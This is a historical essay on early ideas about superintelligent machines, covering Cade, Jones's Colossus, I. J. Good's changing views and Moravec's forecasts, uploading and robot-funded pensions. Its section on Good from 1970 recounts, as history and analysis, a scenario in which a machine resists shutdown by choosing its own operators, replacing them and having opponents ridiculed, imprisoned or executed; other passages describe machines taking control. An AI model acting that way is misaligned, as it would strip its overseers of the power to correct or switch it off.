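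John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and led the field at Stanford, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a 1976 review called "An Unreasonable Book". Judging by Weizenbaum's reply, McCarthy accepted that computers should not do what nobody should do, but saw no objection to a computer psychotherapist if it cured people. He also found the book menacing. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of their own identity don't need to ask how to act, and McCarthy believed that applying this to any particular case would take a priesthood. He challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. The review was also personal in places. It attributed the book to "new left" politics and quarrels over appointments at MIT, which Weizenbaum called indecent.

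Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the cure does. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of people would do human culture more harm than the cures did good. He also said that people need no experts on moral questions, let alone priests.

McCarthy's test is hard to dismiss when survival is at stake. If people must choose between following a machine and dying out, damage to their self-image is a minor harm. But governments rarely face such a clear choice, and Weizenbaum believed that computers had already made one rescue he regretted. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he argues that they arrived in time "to entrench and stabilize" American social and political structures that people might otherwise have rebuilt or allowed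 to totter. A machine that rescues an institution also removes a reason to change it. Good's machine, with its useful political and economic suggestions, might do the same on a much larger scale.

Sarasin (2022), who reread the book in German, finds a contradiction in it. ELIZA shows that the computer is powerless and owes everything to its programmer, yet Weizenbaum also credits computers with power that human reason gives up to them. Both may be true. But if people give up power to a machine that can do so little with it, they may quickly give it up once a machine can do a great deal.

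### Cade's dilemma and Jones's *Colossus*

In 1966, C. M. Cade described how a government might knowingly give up control to a machine. In the passages that lukeprog quotes, Cade expects that building a superhumanly intelligent machine will take a major national effort. A nation that has spent so much will want full use of the machine, including for major policy decisions, and must then decide how much to tell it. The machine will make worse political and economic decisions if the government withholds information, but a government that withholds nothing has virtually handed the country over to it.

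Cade thought rivalry between nations guaranteed that somebody would build a superior, unemotional intelligence, because any major nation led by one would soon dominate the world. Other nations would then have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a nation that already had them. He expected a single central authority to rule the Earth in the end.

Whether governments have so little room depends on what they want. Suppose a government puts a value of *a* on a world in which people stay in charge everywhere, *b* on handing power to its own machine, and *c* on falling under a rival's machine, where *a* > *b* > *c*. Let *t* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth *ta* + (1 − *t*)*c* on average and handing over is worth *b*, so the government does better to hold back if

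*t* > (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*)

With values of 10, 4 and 0, the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. A treaty with good inspections might give it that much confidence. But if the government would prefer ruling the world through its machine to sharing the world with other human governments, *b* is greater than *a* and no amount of trust is enough to justify holding back. Cade seems to have assumed that governments have this preference, even though by his own account the machine would rule.

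D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in the same year, starts from the same rivalry, with the United States and the Soviet Union racing to develop superintelligent computers. One of the computers improves itself until it can take control of the planet. (The name is presumably a coincidence, since the wartime Colossus that Good had worked on was still secret.) In the 1970 film, the computer promises to end war, famine and disease, and tells its maker that people will come to love it. Good had written in his 1965 paper (quoted by Barrat) that such machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". The film's computer offers much of what Good hoped for, but it will kill people who refuse.

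### Good from 1970 to 1998

Good did not trust the natural reply to Cade and Jones, that people can always switch the machine off, as Turing had suggested in 1951. In "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" (1970), which lukeprog quotes at length, he imagines how an ultraintelligent machine might avoid being switched off. It could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men, who would not be worried about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", if possible, just as they should with politicians.

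At the start of this story, the machine only gives advice, which an ordinary employer might take. In 1965 Good had counted on the machine to advise people on how to keep it under control, but now he was describing how they could lose control by following its advice.

Good still thought an ultraintelligent machine might turn out well. Even if the chance of having one soon was small, he argued, the repercussions "good or bad" would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He called for an association to do this, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. As a statistician might, he weighed the importance of an outcome by its probability, so that a 1% chance of one outcome deserved as much attention as a certain outcome that was a hundredth as important. He had reasoned similarly in 1965 about the machine's potential value,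 but then he was considering how much to spend on building it.

In the 1970 paper, Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced humanity. Their society might be complex and interesting, but if machines cannot be conscious, it would be a "zombie world", to which he gave a value of zero. He thought many human societies had been worse than this, with a negative value, because most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. On this reckoning, the loss from extinction depends on how good the human future would otherwise have been, so a writer who expects that future to be miserable has less to fear from the machines. Survival alone is also not worth much, so a machine that saved humanity would have to make people's lives good too.

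Four years later the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz restated Good's opening sentence in "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974). He wrote that the survival of man "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant or develop another form of life. Good had stated the first possibility as a fact and, a few paragraphs later, the second as a risk. Lukasiewicz put them in one sentence and left both uncertain. Both could be true, since humanity could need the machine to survive and still very likely be doomed if it is built.

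Lukasiewicz added that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to predict what such a device would do, though the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible. If he was right, Good had no good reason to be sure that the machine would save anybody, and neither did people who were sure that it would destroy everybody.

By 1982 Good was wondering how to make a machine ethical. This apparently required solving the problems of philosophy, which after 2,500 years were "nowhere near solution". He therefore suggested building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them, an approach that he said "cannot be ruled out".

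The plan has some merit as a way of doing philosophy, but as a safety measure it has the same problem as the 1965 proviso, because people would need to trust the machine before they had the ethics that was supposed to make it trustworthy. They also could not easily check its answers, because philosophers have no agreed procedure for recognising a correct theory of ethics. The plan might work with a machine that only answers questions, but Good had shown in 1970 how much a machine could do just by making recommendations.

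Good gave his last known verdict in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society honoured him with its Computer Pioneer Award. The society asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech, and he wrote a playful one in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good quotes his Cold War sentence about the survival of man and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He writes that international competition makes it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and that he thinks people are lemmings.

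Good had changed his mind about the odds of human survival and about whether people could improve them. Barrat calls this a U-turn, and Pendleton remembered it as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion, but Good does not retract that prediction. Machines can take over only if they become very capable, and he now seems to regard this as inevitable. He had already recognized the danger in 1959, when he mentioned the possible extermination of the human race. In the note, which is very short, he presents his view as a suspicion, gives one reason for it, and does not mention the association or the safeguards he had once hoped for.

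Some people today remember Good mainly for his warning. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists him after Wiener among the early people to warn about AI, because he pointed out that rapid self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. This fits his views in 1970 or 1998 better than his 1965 paper, in which he wanted a superintelligent machine built as soon as possible.

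With the one word changed, his old sentence reads "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Taken literally, this implies that people would be safe if they did not build the machine, or perhaps if they built it late. Good despaired because he thought they would not hold back, which was the argument Cade had made in 1966. If Barrat is right about what worried Good during the Cold War, rivalry between armed states was one of the dangers Good had hoped the machine would remove. By 1998 he thought the same kind of rivalry would prevent anyone from protecting humanity against the machine.

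## Moravec's case that civilisation needs intelligent machines to last, 1978–1988

Good came to think that rivalry between nations would make people build the machines that replaced them. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford, thought much the same and was cheerful about it. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) argued that a human race that gave up technical progress would almost certainly die out, while a civilisation that kept growing might last for ever, though it would come to consist of machines.

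### How much computer a mind needs

Moravec worked on computer vision, and his computer was far too slow for it. His supervisor, John McCarthy, held that existing machines were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he disagreed and tried to work out how much more computing power was needed.

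The 1978 essay measures computing by how unpredictable a device is. If it can move to any of *N* equally likely states in a time *t*, its power is

log₂*N* / *t*

bits per second. A rock scores zero. Moravec gave the brain 40 billion neurons, each able to switch 1,000 times a second, which makes 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10, a computer popular with AI researchers, carried out a million instructions a second. Each instruction combined one of 2⁵ commands with one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, or 27 bits of choice. After some corrections, chiefly because different sequences of instructions can produce the same result, he put the machine at about ten million bits per second. Dividing one figure by the other gives four million, which he rounds to "about a million".

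He checked this estimate against eyesight. The eye handles ten images a second, and he took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as deep as the layer of cells that does one simple operation, such as finding edges. The cortex would therefore do 10,000 such operations a second, while a computer needed about two minutes for one. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow for vision and, since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, again a million times too slow to match the whole brain.

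Moravec makes an arithmetic error in this check. He converts 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour, but the correct number is 36 million, which makes the computer 1.2 million times too slow at vision and 12 million times too slow for the whole brain. His companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), reaches 100,000 by sounder reasoning. It starts with a factor of 1.6 million and allows a tenfold reduction because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. The error has little effect on the forecast because, on his figures, the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, so a tenfold error shifts the date by five years.

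Moravec estimated that matching one person would take 10,000 of the largest scientific computers, at a cost of a hundred billion dollars in 1978 prices. Twenty years of falling prices would reduce this to ten million dollars.

Moravec based his date of 2010 for "truly smart machines" on a separate argument, an analogy with evolution. He estimated that evolution took 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, another 300 million to vertebrates of limited intelligence, and 300 million more to people. Electronic switches existed by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected the last step to take thirty years too. Moravec chose the milestones himself, which partly explains why the two timelines match so neatly.

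Moravec had better evidence that intelligence is not a fluke. By his dating, the ancestors of octopuses and humans diverged a billion years ago, when the most complicated animals resembled hydras, yet a small octopus can learn to open a container of food. Crows and whales also evolved intelligence along separate lines. This suggests that moderate intelligence evolves fairly easily. It is much weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, which has evolved only once.

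### The revised estimate in *Mind Children*

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) again based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina. *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, sets out the calculation. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting about ten results a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one result. The retina therefore does the equivalent of a billion instructions a second, about as much as the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a "compromise factor" of 10,000 between these two ratios, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

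Scaling by neurons alone would have given one trillion, and by volume alone a hundred trillion. Since he now had the cost of computing falling a thousandfold every twenty years, the choice between them was worth about thirteen years. He later switched to volume. His successive estimates were these:

| Year | Power of a human brain | When machines would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations a second | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
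| 1978 | 40 trillion bits a second | A $10 million computer by the 21st century; truly smart machines by 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion instructions a second | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010; a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
| 1999 | 100 trillion operations a second | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Supercomputers improved faster and cost less than Moravec had forecast in the book. In 2004, as he notes, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. But nobody had a program that would turn the cluster into a mind, and no truly smart machine appeared by 2010.

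Moravec planned to develop the programs by letting robots repeat the evolution of animals. In *After Life* he expected affordable general-purpose robots by about 2000. Later models would learn from internal signals of success and trouble, so an owner could say "bad" to one that vacuumed an occupied room. By 2020 robots would rehearse actions in a simulated world before trying them, and by 2030 they could use reasoning software bought from the conventional AI industry.

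Moravec thought such robots might even be kind. If a robot modelled the minds of the people around it and received a trouble signal whenever the model showed distress, its conditioning would teach it to avoid causing distress. This is the closest the article comes to Good's proviso. The scheme still has the problem Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw, because a robot can also avoid the signal by staying away from unhappy people.

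### Why nobody should stop

In 1978 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines, "however benevolent", threaten human existence because they are alternative inhabitants of the same ecological niche. Grey squirrels have displaced red ones across most of England without malice. The machines would be cheaper to make and keep than people, especially away from Earth. Putting people on the moon had cost forty billion dollars, while landing machines on Mars had cost one billion. He imagined factories in the asteroids building robots that would build more factories, growing exponentially as long as they reproduced faster than they wore out.

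He then asked why any sane person would not delay all this as long as possible, and gave two answers. One was that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would succumb to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. In 1966 Cade had said something similar about governments, though he regarded the result as a dictatorship.

Moravec argued that rivalry prevents any one country from stopping the development of intelligent machines alone, and that if every country stopped, the result would be "almost certain extinction", because the universe is "one random event after another". He repeated the second argument on pages 100–101 of *Mind Children*, in a passage that lukeprog reprints, saying that people have "very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". His list of possible disasters hardly changed between 1978 and 1988, except that the sun goes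 nova in the earlier version and expands in the later one.

Unlike Good's argument, Moravec's relies on growth. Bigger disasters are rarer, so a culture whose defences grow fast enough can stay ahead of them, and has "a finite chance of surviving forever". "Finite" here means greater than zero, and Moravec does not claim the chance is large.

### The argument in numbers

An illustration with invented figures shows how this could work. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year, which would defeat Good's hope of "surviving indefinitely", leaves a chance of about 0.005% of lasting 10,000 years. Suppose instead that the hazard starts there and falls by 1% a year as the culture grows. All the future hazards then add up to 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, and the chance of surviving for ever is

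exp(−0.001/0.01) = exp(−0.1) ≈ 90%

About 95% of the total danger falls in the first three centuries. A culture that gets through those is probably safe for good.

The growth must be fast enough. If the hazard falls by only 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−10), which is 0.005% again. If the hazard falls in inverse proportion to the culture's age, the yearly risks still add up without limit, so the culture is doomed. Moravec's reasoning is therefore valid, and he was right to insist on rapid growth. How much this matters in practice depends on the initial hazard.

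### How dangerous nature is

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the natural part of that hazard from how long the species has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so they are almost certain that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, and they think the true rate is probably below that too. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the probable upper limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

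One objection is that anyone who estimates extinction risk from their species' history must belong to a species that survived, however unlikely its survival was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found it small in most cases. If the risk were very high, most of the few species that survived to develop science would have developed it quickly and have a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. This reasoning fails if science can hardly ever develop early, which they consider implausible.

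Their upper limits also fit what geologists and astronomers know about particular dangers. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the lava floods linked to mass extinctions occur every twenty or thirty million years. The expansion of the sun is billions of years away.

These figures are consistent with the long-run argument, since even an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 would eventually be fatal, but they weaken the case for haste. At the probable upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, delaying intelligent machines by a century would expose humanity to an extra natural risk of at most about 0.11%. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, the extra risk would be about 0.7%. As with Good's call for an early machine, waiting is better if it reduces the risk from the machines by more than it adds in natural risk.

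The same comparison works without a fixed delay. Let *h* be today's yearly hazard, *s* the rate at which it falls without superintelligent machines, and *f* the faster rate at which it falls with them. Let *q* be the chance that the machines themselves bring everything to an end soon after people build them. Building them improves the odds of lasting for ever only if

*q* < 1 − exp(−(*h*/*s* − *h*/*f*))

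This example uses invented values of 0.2% a year for *s* and 1% for *f*. With *h* at 0.1%, the machines are worth building if *q* is below about 33%, which a brave person might accept. With *h* at 1 in 87,000, *q* must be below about 0.46%. Moravec expected the machines to displace people, so he could hardly have offered odds like that to anyone who wanted the human species to last.

Moravec sometimes defended technological progress by arguing against reversing it. In a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, he said that if people reversed the evolution of technology, "most of us would starve". That is probably true, and his extinction argument is a fair reply to people who would stop technological development for good, but neither is a reply to people who would continue it more slowly.

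### Dangers that grow with competence

All the disasters on Moravec's list come from nature or aliens rather than people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater, and their ceilings do not cover those risks because nobody had nuclear weapons for most of the last 200,000 years. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended the species, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious ceiling. Old dangers can also get worse, since a disease that might once have killed one isolated population can now spread by plane. More recently, the risk researcher Seth Baum cautioned that the estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues does not account for how natural shocks might combine with the fragility of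 modern systems.

Growing competence therefore reduces some hazards and adds others. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which reduced one of Moravec's dangers without superintelligence, but the same civilisation also built the missiles. If technology adds a hazard of even 1 in 100,000 a year that never declines, the chance of surviving for ever returns to zero, however quickly natural hazards shrink.

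Moravec could answer that spreading out helps here too, since a nuclear war on Earth would not reach a settlement near Saturn. But some dangers spread the same way the culture does. He describes one in *Mind Children*, as a possible reason why we have not heard from other civilisations. A message drifts between the galaxies for millions of years until it reaches a young civilisation advanced enough to receive it and naive enough to act on it. That civilisation then sends out astronomical numbers of copies and is destroyed. A civilisation made of software would be especially vulnerable to such a message.

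Human-made dangers can also support the case for the machines. If war and weapons put the real hazard nearer to 0.1% a year than to 1 in 87,000, the machines would have much more risk to remove, and the generous limit on *q* would apply again. I think this is the best way to defend the argument, but it fits badly with Moravec's first answer, because if nations build the machines for fear of falling behind, the early machines will be working for those rival nations.

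### Mind children and the genetic takeover

Moravec called the machines "mind children" because they would inherit people's ideas but not their genes. He compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns that still needed a parent's constant attention, and expected machines to become as complex as people within the next century and then surpass them.

People inherit their bodies through genes and their culture through language, books and computers. So far culture has depended on genes, because a library is useless without living readers. Moravec argues that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will no longer be needed. He calls this a genetic takeover, a term the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had used for his theory that DNA replaced an earlier form of heredity in clay crystals.

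The takeover makes people unnecessary to their culture, but that alone doesn't mean they disappear. Moravec's picture of a world in which the human race "has been swept away" also depends on his other premise, that machines and people compete for the same resources and the machines win.

In 1978 Moravec offered the consolation that the machine civilisation "will certainly take along everything we consider important", including the information in human minds and genes, and could recreate a whole human community if the occasion arose. "Certainly" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where the societies that expand fastest come to dominate. An archive of human genomes and music takes up room and needs repair, so a line of machines that discarded it would have a tiny advantage over one that kept it. Even a tiny advantage would matter over the eternity Moravec was considering.

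### Moving a mind into a computer

Moravec admitted that some people would not enjoy being upstaged by their creations, and he offered them uploading. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) calls it a solution to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake people in every area. He had been working on the idea for a decade. *MindChildren* (2003) includes a recollection of corresponding with him around 1976 and receiving an early article about transferring a living brain neuron by neuron.

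The operation in the 1978 essay goes as follows:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans a clump of about 100 neurons.
2. It writes a program that models the clump, runs the program on a computer beside the patient, and feeds it the signals that the real neurons receive.
3. The surgeon and the patient check that the simulation is accurate.
4. The patient presses a button that puts the simulation in place of the clump, then releases it and presses again. There should be no difference.
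5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next.
6. When the whole brain is in the computer, the surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

A brain with 40 billion neurons would have 400 million clumps, so even at one clump a second the operation would take nearly thirteen years. *After Life* describes the later version, in which the surgeon works through the brain in thin layers and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies.

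The button is a weaker test than it seems. The surgeon has tuned the simulation to send the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient would report no difference even if some part of their experience had gone.

Moravec's main defence is a theory he calls pattern identity, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He prefers it to what he calls body identity, under which a person is a particular piece of matter and a copy is an impostor. He compares a person to a sentence, which remains one sentence however many books contain it. On his view, two running copies of a mind begin as one person and become two as their experiences diverge. Destroying one immediately would therefore kill nobody, but destroying it after a year would be murder. He thinks a recent backup should comfort someone in danger, and he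 dismisses any remaining terror as left over from the time when people had only one copy.

Even if Moravec is right, the patient does not last in anything like the original form. An uploaded mind could think a thousand times faster, edit itself and travel between planets by laser. It could also merge its memories with other people's, and Moravec expected the temptation to acquire their superior skills would be overwhelming. In the long run "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", while your own memories spread to other minds. He would include dolphins, elephants and whales in the merging. The end result is a single civilisation turning lifeless matter into mind, where it no longer makes sense to ask who survived the operation.

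The virus on Moravec's list is deadly to human beings, but his remedy protects only their culture and the minds that chose to join it. On his account, the human species dies out either way, from plague or an asteroid if people stop developing intelligent machines, or through replacement by the machines if they continue, and replacement comes much sooner. He did not see this as a tragedy, writing in 1978 that people are mortal anyway and live on only through their children and their culture, so they should rejoice to see the culture made robust. He later proposed that the robot industries pay a pension to support, in the meantime, those who preferred to keep their bodies.

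## Plans for robot industries to support a retired humanity, 1976–1999

Before Moravec proposed his pension, James Albus wanted every citizen to own part of the robot industries. Albus was an engineer who by the early 1980s headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. He wrote about the subject in *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (Albus, 1975), for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, and then at book length in *Peoples' capitalism* (Albus, 1976).

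Under the plan Moravec (1993) summarises in *The Age of Robots*, trusts would own the automated industries, every citizen would hold stock in the trusts, and most people would live off the income. Those who squandered their stock could work for others.

### Albus's plan and Nilsson's question

Albus explained the engineering in *Industrial Robot Technology and Productivity Improvement* (Albus, 1982), a paper in the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment report *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982). He expected the first fully automatic factories around the turn of the century. They would make parts for other automatic factories, so each generation of machines would build cheaper and better ones. Computing costs had fallen by 20% a year for thirty years, enough to reduce a $1,000 cost to $1.24. He thought this was partly because engineers used computers to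 design and build computers. If factory costs fell in the same way, the products might eventually cost only slightly more than their raw materials and energy. Good had made a similar argument about minds, but Albus's version doesn't require a machine that is cleverer than people.

He argued that robots need not cause unemployment, because the amount of work is not fixed. A typical robot cost $30,000 to $80,000 to install, which meant two to four years of work for somebody. The robot market was growing by about 35% a year, and he thought that as long as this continued, making robots would create jobs about as fast as using them eliminated jobs.

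Making robots creates enough jobs to replace the ones lost only if the number of robots grows quickly. Suppose each robot replaces one worker for as long as it runs, and takes three years of human work to make. If the number of robots grows by 35% a year, then for every 100 robots already running, manufacturers build 35 more, which employs 105 people, about as many as the 100 robots replaced. If growth slows to 10%, manufacturing employs only 30, and fewer still once robots build the robots.

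Albus recommended retraining first, then, after a decade or so, a working week of 30, 20 or even 10 hours. To make that affordable, the country would have to spread ownership of robots, for example through employee stock plans or semi-public mutual funds. If everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, he wrote, everyone would be financially independent and all work could be voluntary. He called the result an "everypersons' aristocracy" and thought it might take two centuries. He considered it premature to worry about running out of work while there was still poverty, hunger and disease to eliminate. He was still promoting "peoples' capitalism" in *Path to a Better World* (Albus, 2011).

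In "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" (1984), Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI International in California, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people ought to welcome this. He thought people feared losing jobs that most of them would rather not do because most depended on a job for their income and many also depended on it for their sense of worth. Albus's dividends would replace the lost income but would not give people a new purpose.

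### Four generations of universal robots

Moravec expected robots to take all the jobs within fifty years. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he described four generations of universal robots, mass-produced machines that would run different programs for different physical tasks. He measured the speed of their computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An ordinary desktop computer of the time ran at about one MIPS.

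His example is a robot cooking beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow on the cabinet as it chops the beef, and keeps doing so until the owner moves it or persuades the software company to fix the program. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, such as chopping with the left hand or the right, and each is assigned a number for how desirable it is. Collisions lower the numbers for whatever the robot has just done and successes raise them, so after enough bangs it changes hands. A third-generation robot rehearses the meal in a simulated kitchen, where it bangs its simulated elbow, and then cooks the real meal properly the first time.

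The fourth generation adds reasoning and language. Moravec writes that if someone mentions that water is running into the bath, the robot can work out that the bath will overflow and go to turn off the tap. It can also accept very general instructions, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

Each generation of robots was supposed to do on board what factory supercomputers had done for the previous one. The first robots could learn little themselves, so supercomputers would do the learning for them, and the second generation would learn on its own. By the second generation, supercomputers would be simulating robots at work, and the third generation would run such simulations itself. The third generation's most complicated programs would come from factory machines that reasoned like STRIPS, the planning program Nilsson had helped to write for SRI's robot Shakey around 1970. The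 fourth generation would do that reasoning itself.

Moravec gave somewhat later dates in "Superhumanism," Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*. He raised his figure for computing power in "Rise of the Robots," an article in the December 1999 *Scientific American*.

| Generation | New ability | Dates given in 1993 | Dates given in 1995 | Power given in 1993–94 | Power given in 1999 |
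|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Finding its way and handling objects | 2000–2010 | About 2010 | 1,000 MIPS | 5,000 MIPS |
| Second | Learning from experience | 2010–2020 | 2020 | 30,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS |
| Third | Simulating the world | 2020–2030 | 2030 | 1 million MIPS | 5 million MIPS |
| Fourth | Reasoning | 2030–2040 | About 2040 | 30 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS |

The 1993 essay gives the fourth generation 3 million MIPS. This is presumably a mistake, since Moravec thought at the time that a human brain was equivalent to 10 million MIPS. The table uses the figure of 30 million from *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994).

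### What became of the forecasts

Moravec knew how badly earlier predictions about robots had turned out. In 1999, he counted only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots in the world, and the companies that made them were struggling or defunct. Most of the robots followed wires buried in factory floors. More advanced ones did not need wires, but customers sent them back if they got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs after a month of flawless work. He thought a robot had to work for six months before its first such failure, and that 1,000 MIPS of computing power, about the brainpower of a guppy, would be enough to achieve this.

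He expected small robot vacuum cleaners to open a mass market. They would fit under furniture and return to a dock to recharge and empty their dust. Later models would have arms for dusting and picking things up, and further development would lead, perhaps by 2010, to a universal robot the size of a person.

The vacuum cleaners arrived, with iRobot selling the Roomba from 2002 and a model that emptied itself into its dock by 2018. But they had not developed into universal robots by 2010. Moravec had already begun to allow more time, and his later essay, *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, puts robots that can do most simple chores at about 2020. In Moravec (2003), the best robots are still no smarter than the first tiny vertebrates, though he expects their successors to reach the human scale before 2050.

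Even 2020 was too early. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid household robot, and planned to have employees steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. By Moravec's 1993 dates, a household robot of 2025 should have been able to rehearse a new chore in simulation and get it right the first time. Engineers do train robots in simulation, but mostly on large computers before the robots start work, as Moravec had imagined for the second generation.

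A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the delay. Nvidia rates Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that it began selling in August 2025, at up to about 2,000 trillion operations a second, twenty times the 100 trillion instructions a second that Moravec thought would match a human brain. The comparison overstates the chip's power, because its operations use very short numbers, while Moravec's instructions could add ten-digit ones. Still, he wrote in 1999 that if his assumption about computing power was wrong, robots with enough of it would still lack some skills. Progress on housework, at least, has lagged behind the hardware, which suggests that McCarthy was partly right when he told Moravec in the 1970s that the field was short of ideas.

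Moravec's prediction about reasoning was much more accurate. In 1991, he expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in forty years, and AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, five years before that date. His prediction about employment was less accurate. He told Platt that unemployment in Europe was up to around 15% and would essentially never fall again, but it was about 6% in the European Union in 2024.

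His pension scheme depends on machines eventually doing nearly all the work that people now get paid for, not on these dates or on whether cooks or mathematicians lose their jobs first.

### Why the money stops

Moravec thought that people who lost their jobs in farming and manufacturing could, for a while, find work serving or amusing each other. He expected this to fail eventually, because the people who provide services have to get their food from somewhere.

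A hairdresser, for example, buys bread from a bakery whose workers pay her to cut their hair, so her money comes back to her. If robots take over the bakery, she still needs bread, but the robots don't need haircuts. She can cut a musician's hair and spend the money on a concert, but whenever either of them buys a loaf, some of their money goes to the bakery for good. The price of bread falls, because robots are cheap and customers are poor. In what Moravec calls the "ridiculous extreme", no money flows back at all, and the robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

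Moravec pointed out that the extreme case leaves out the owners. Workers can lose their jobs to machines, but under present law stockholders collect dividends until they sell, and they would still want services such as haircuts. The economy could therefore settle into something like feudalism, with robots as serfs, shareholders as lords and everyone else competing to serve the shareholders. Moravec thought that people with the vote and plenty of free time would not put up with this for long.

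Moravec proposed to change the system in the United States through social security, which he noted already transferred income from workers to retired people. He expected that there would soon be too few workers to support the large postwar generation, so the government would probably have to subsidise pensions from general taxes. By expanding the subsidy gradually, the government could pass corporate taxes on robot industries to the public. As machines took more jobs, it would lower the retirement age, first for older workers and eventually to birth. Moravec liked the word "pension" because he was describing a long, comfortable retirement for the whole "original-model human race".

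In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from about 1993, Moravec says that he accepts redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes". He answers the usual objection, that it weakens the incentive to work, by saying that there is no point in giving people a strong incentive to work harder when even their best efforts are no match for the machines.

### What the pension would cost

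Take an economy that produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to owners. Robots then take over all the work, and wages fall to zero. If output stays at 100, the government must tax 60% of it to give people what they earned before. If the robots double output to 200, a tax of 30% is enough. In general, if output grows to *g* times its old level, the tax must be

60% / *g*

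so a tenfold increase in output would bring it down to 6%.

Lowering the retirement age in steps would spread out the change. Suppose everyone lives to 80, there are equal numbers of people of every age, and everyone older than *R* gets the same pension, set so that paying it to the whole population would cost 60 units. The tax is then

60% × (1 − *R*/80) / *g*

This comes to about 11% with retirement at 65 and output at its old level, 20% with retirement at 40 and output up by half, and 30% with retirement at birth and output doubled. People who still work also get their wages, so the voters who have to approve each step don't lose by it.

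These rates look modest because they only protect the amount people used to receive. At 30%, the public still gets 60 units, while the owners' remainder rises from 40 to 140. To keep their previous share of output, people would need a 60% tax however productive the robots became. Albus's plan does better in this respect because a citizen's stock would pay more as the industries grew.

By 1999 Moravec doubted that human owners would be there to collect the other 140 units. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his book *Robot*, describes companies that people own "only nominally", and in *Scientific American* he wrote of corporations with no human employees or investors. In such an economy, nobody would receive dividends. People would get a share of the machines' output only through taxes, and the companies would spend the rest on their own projects.

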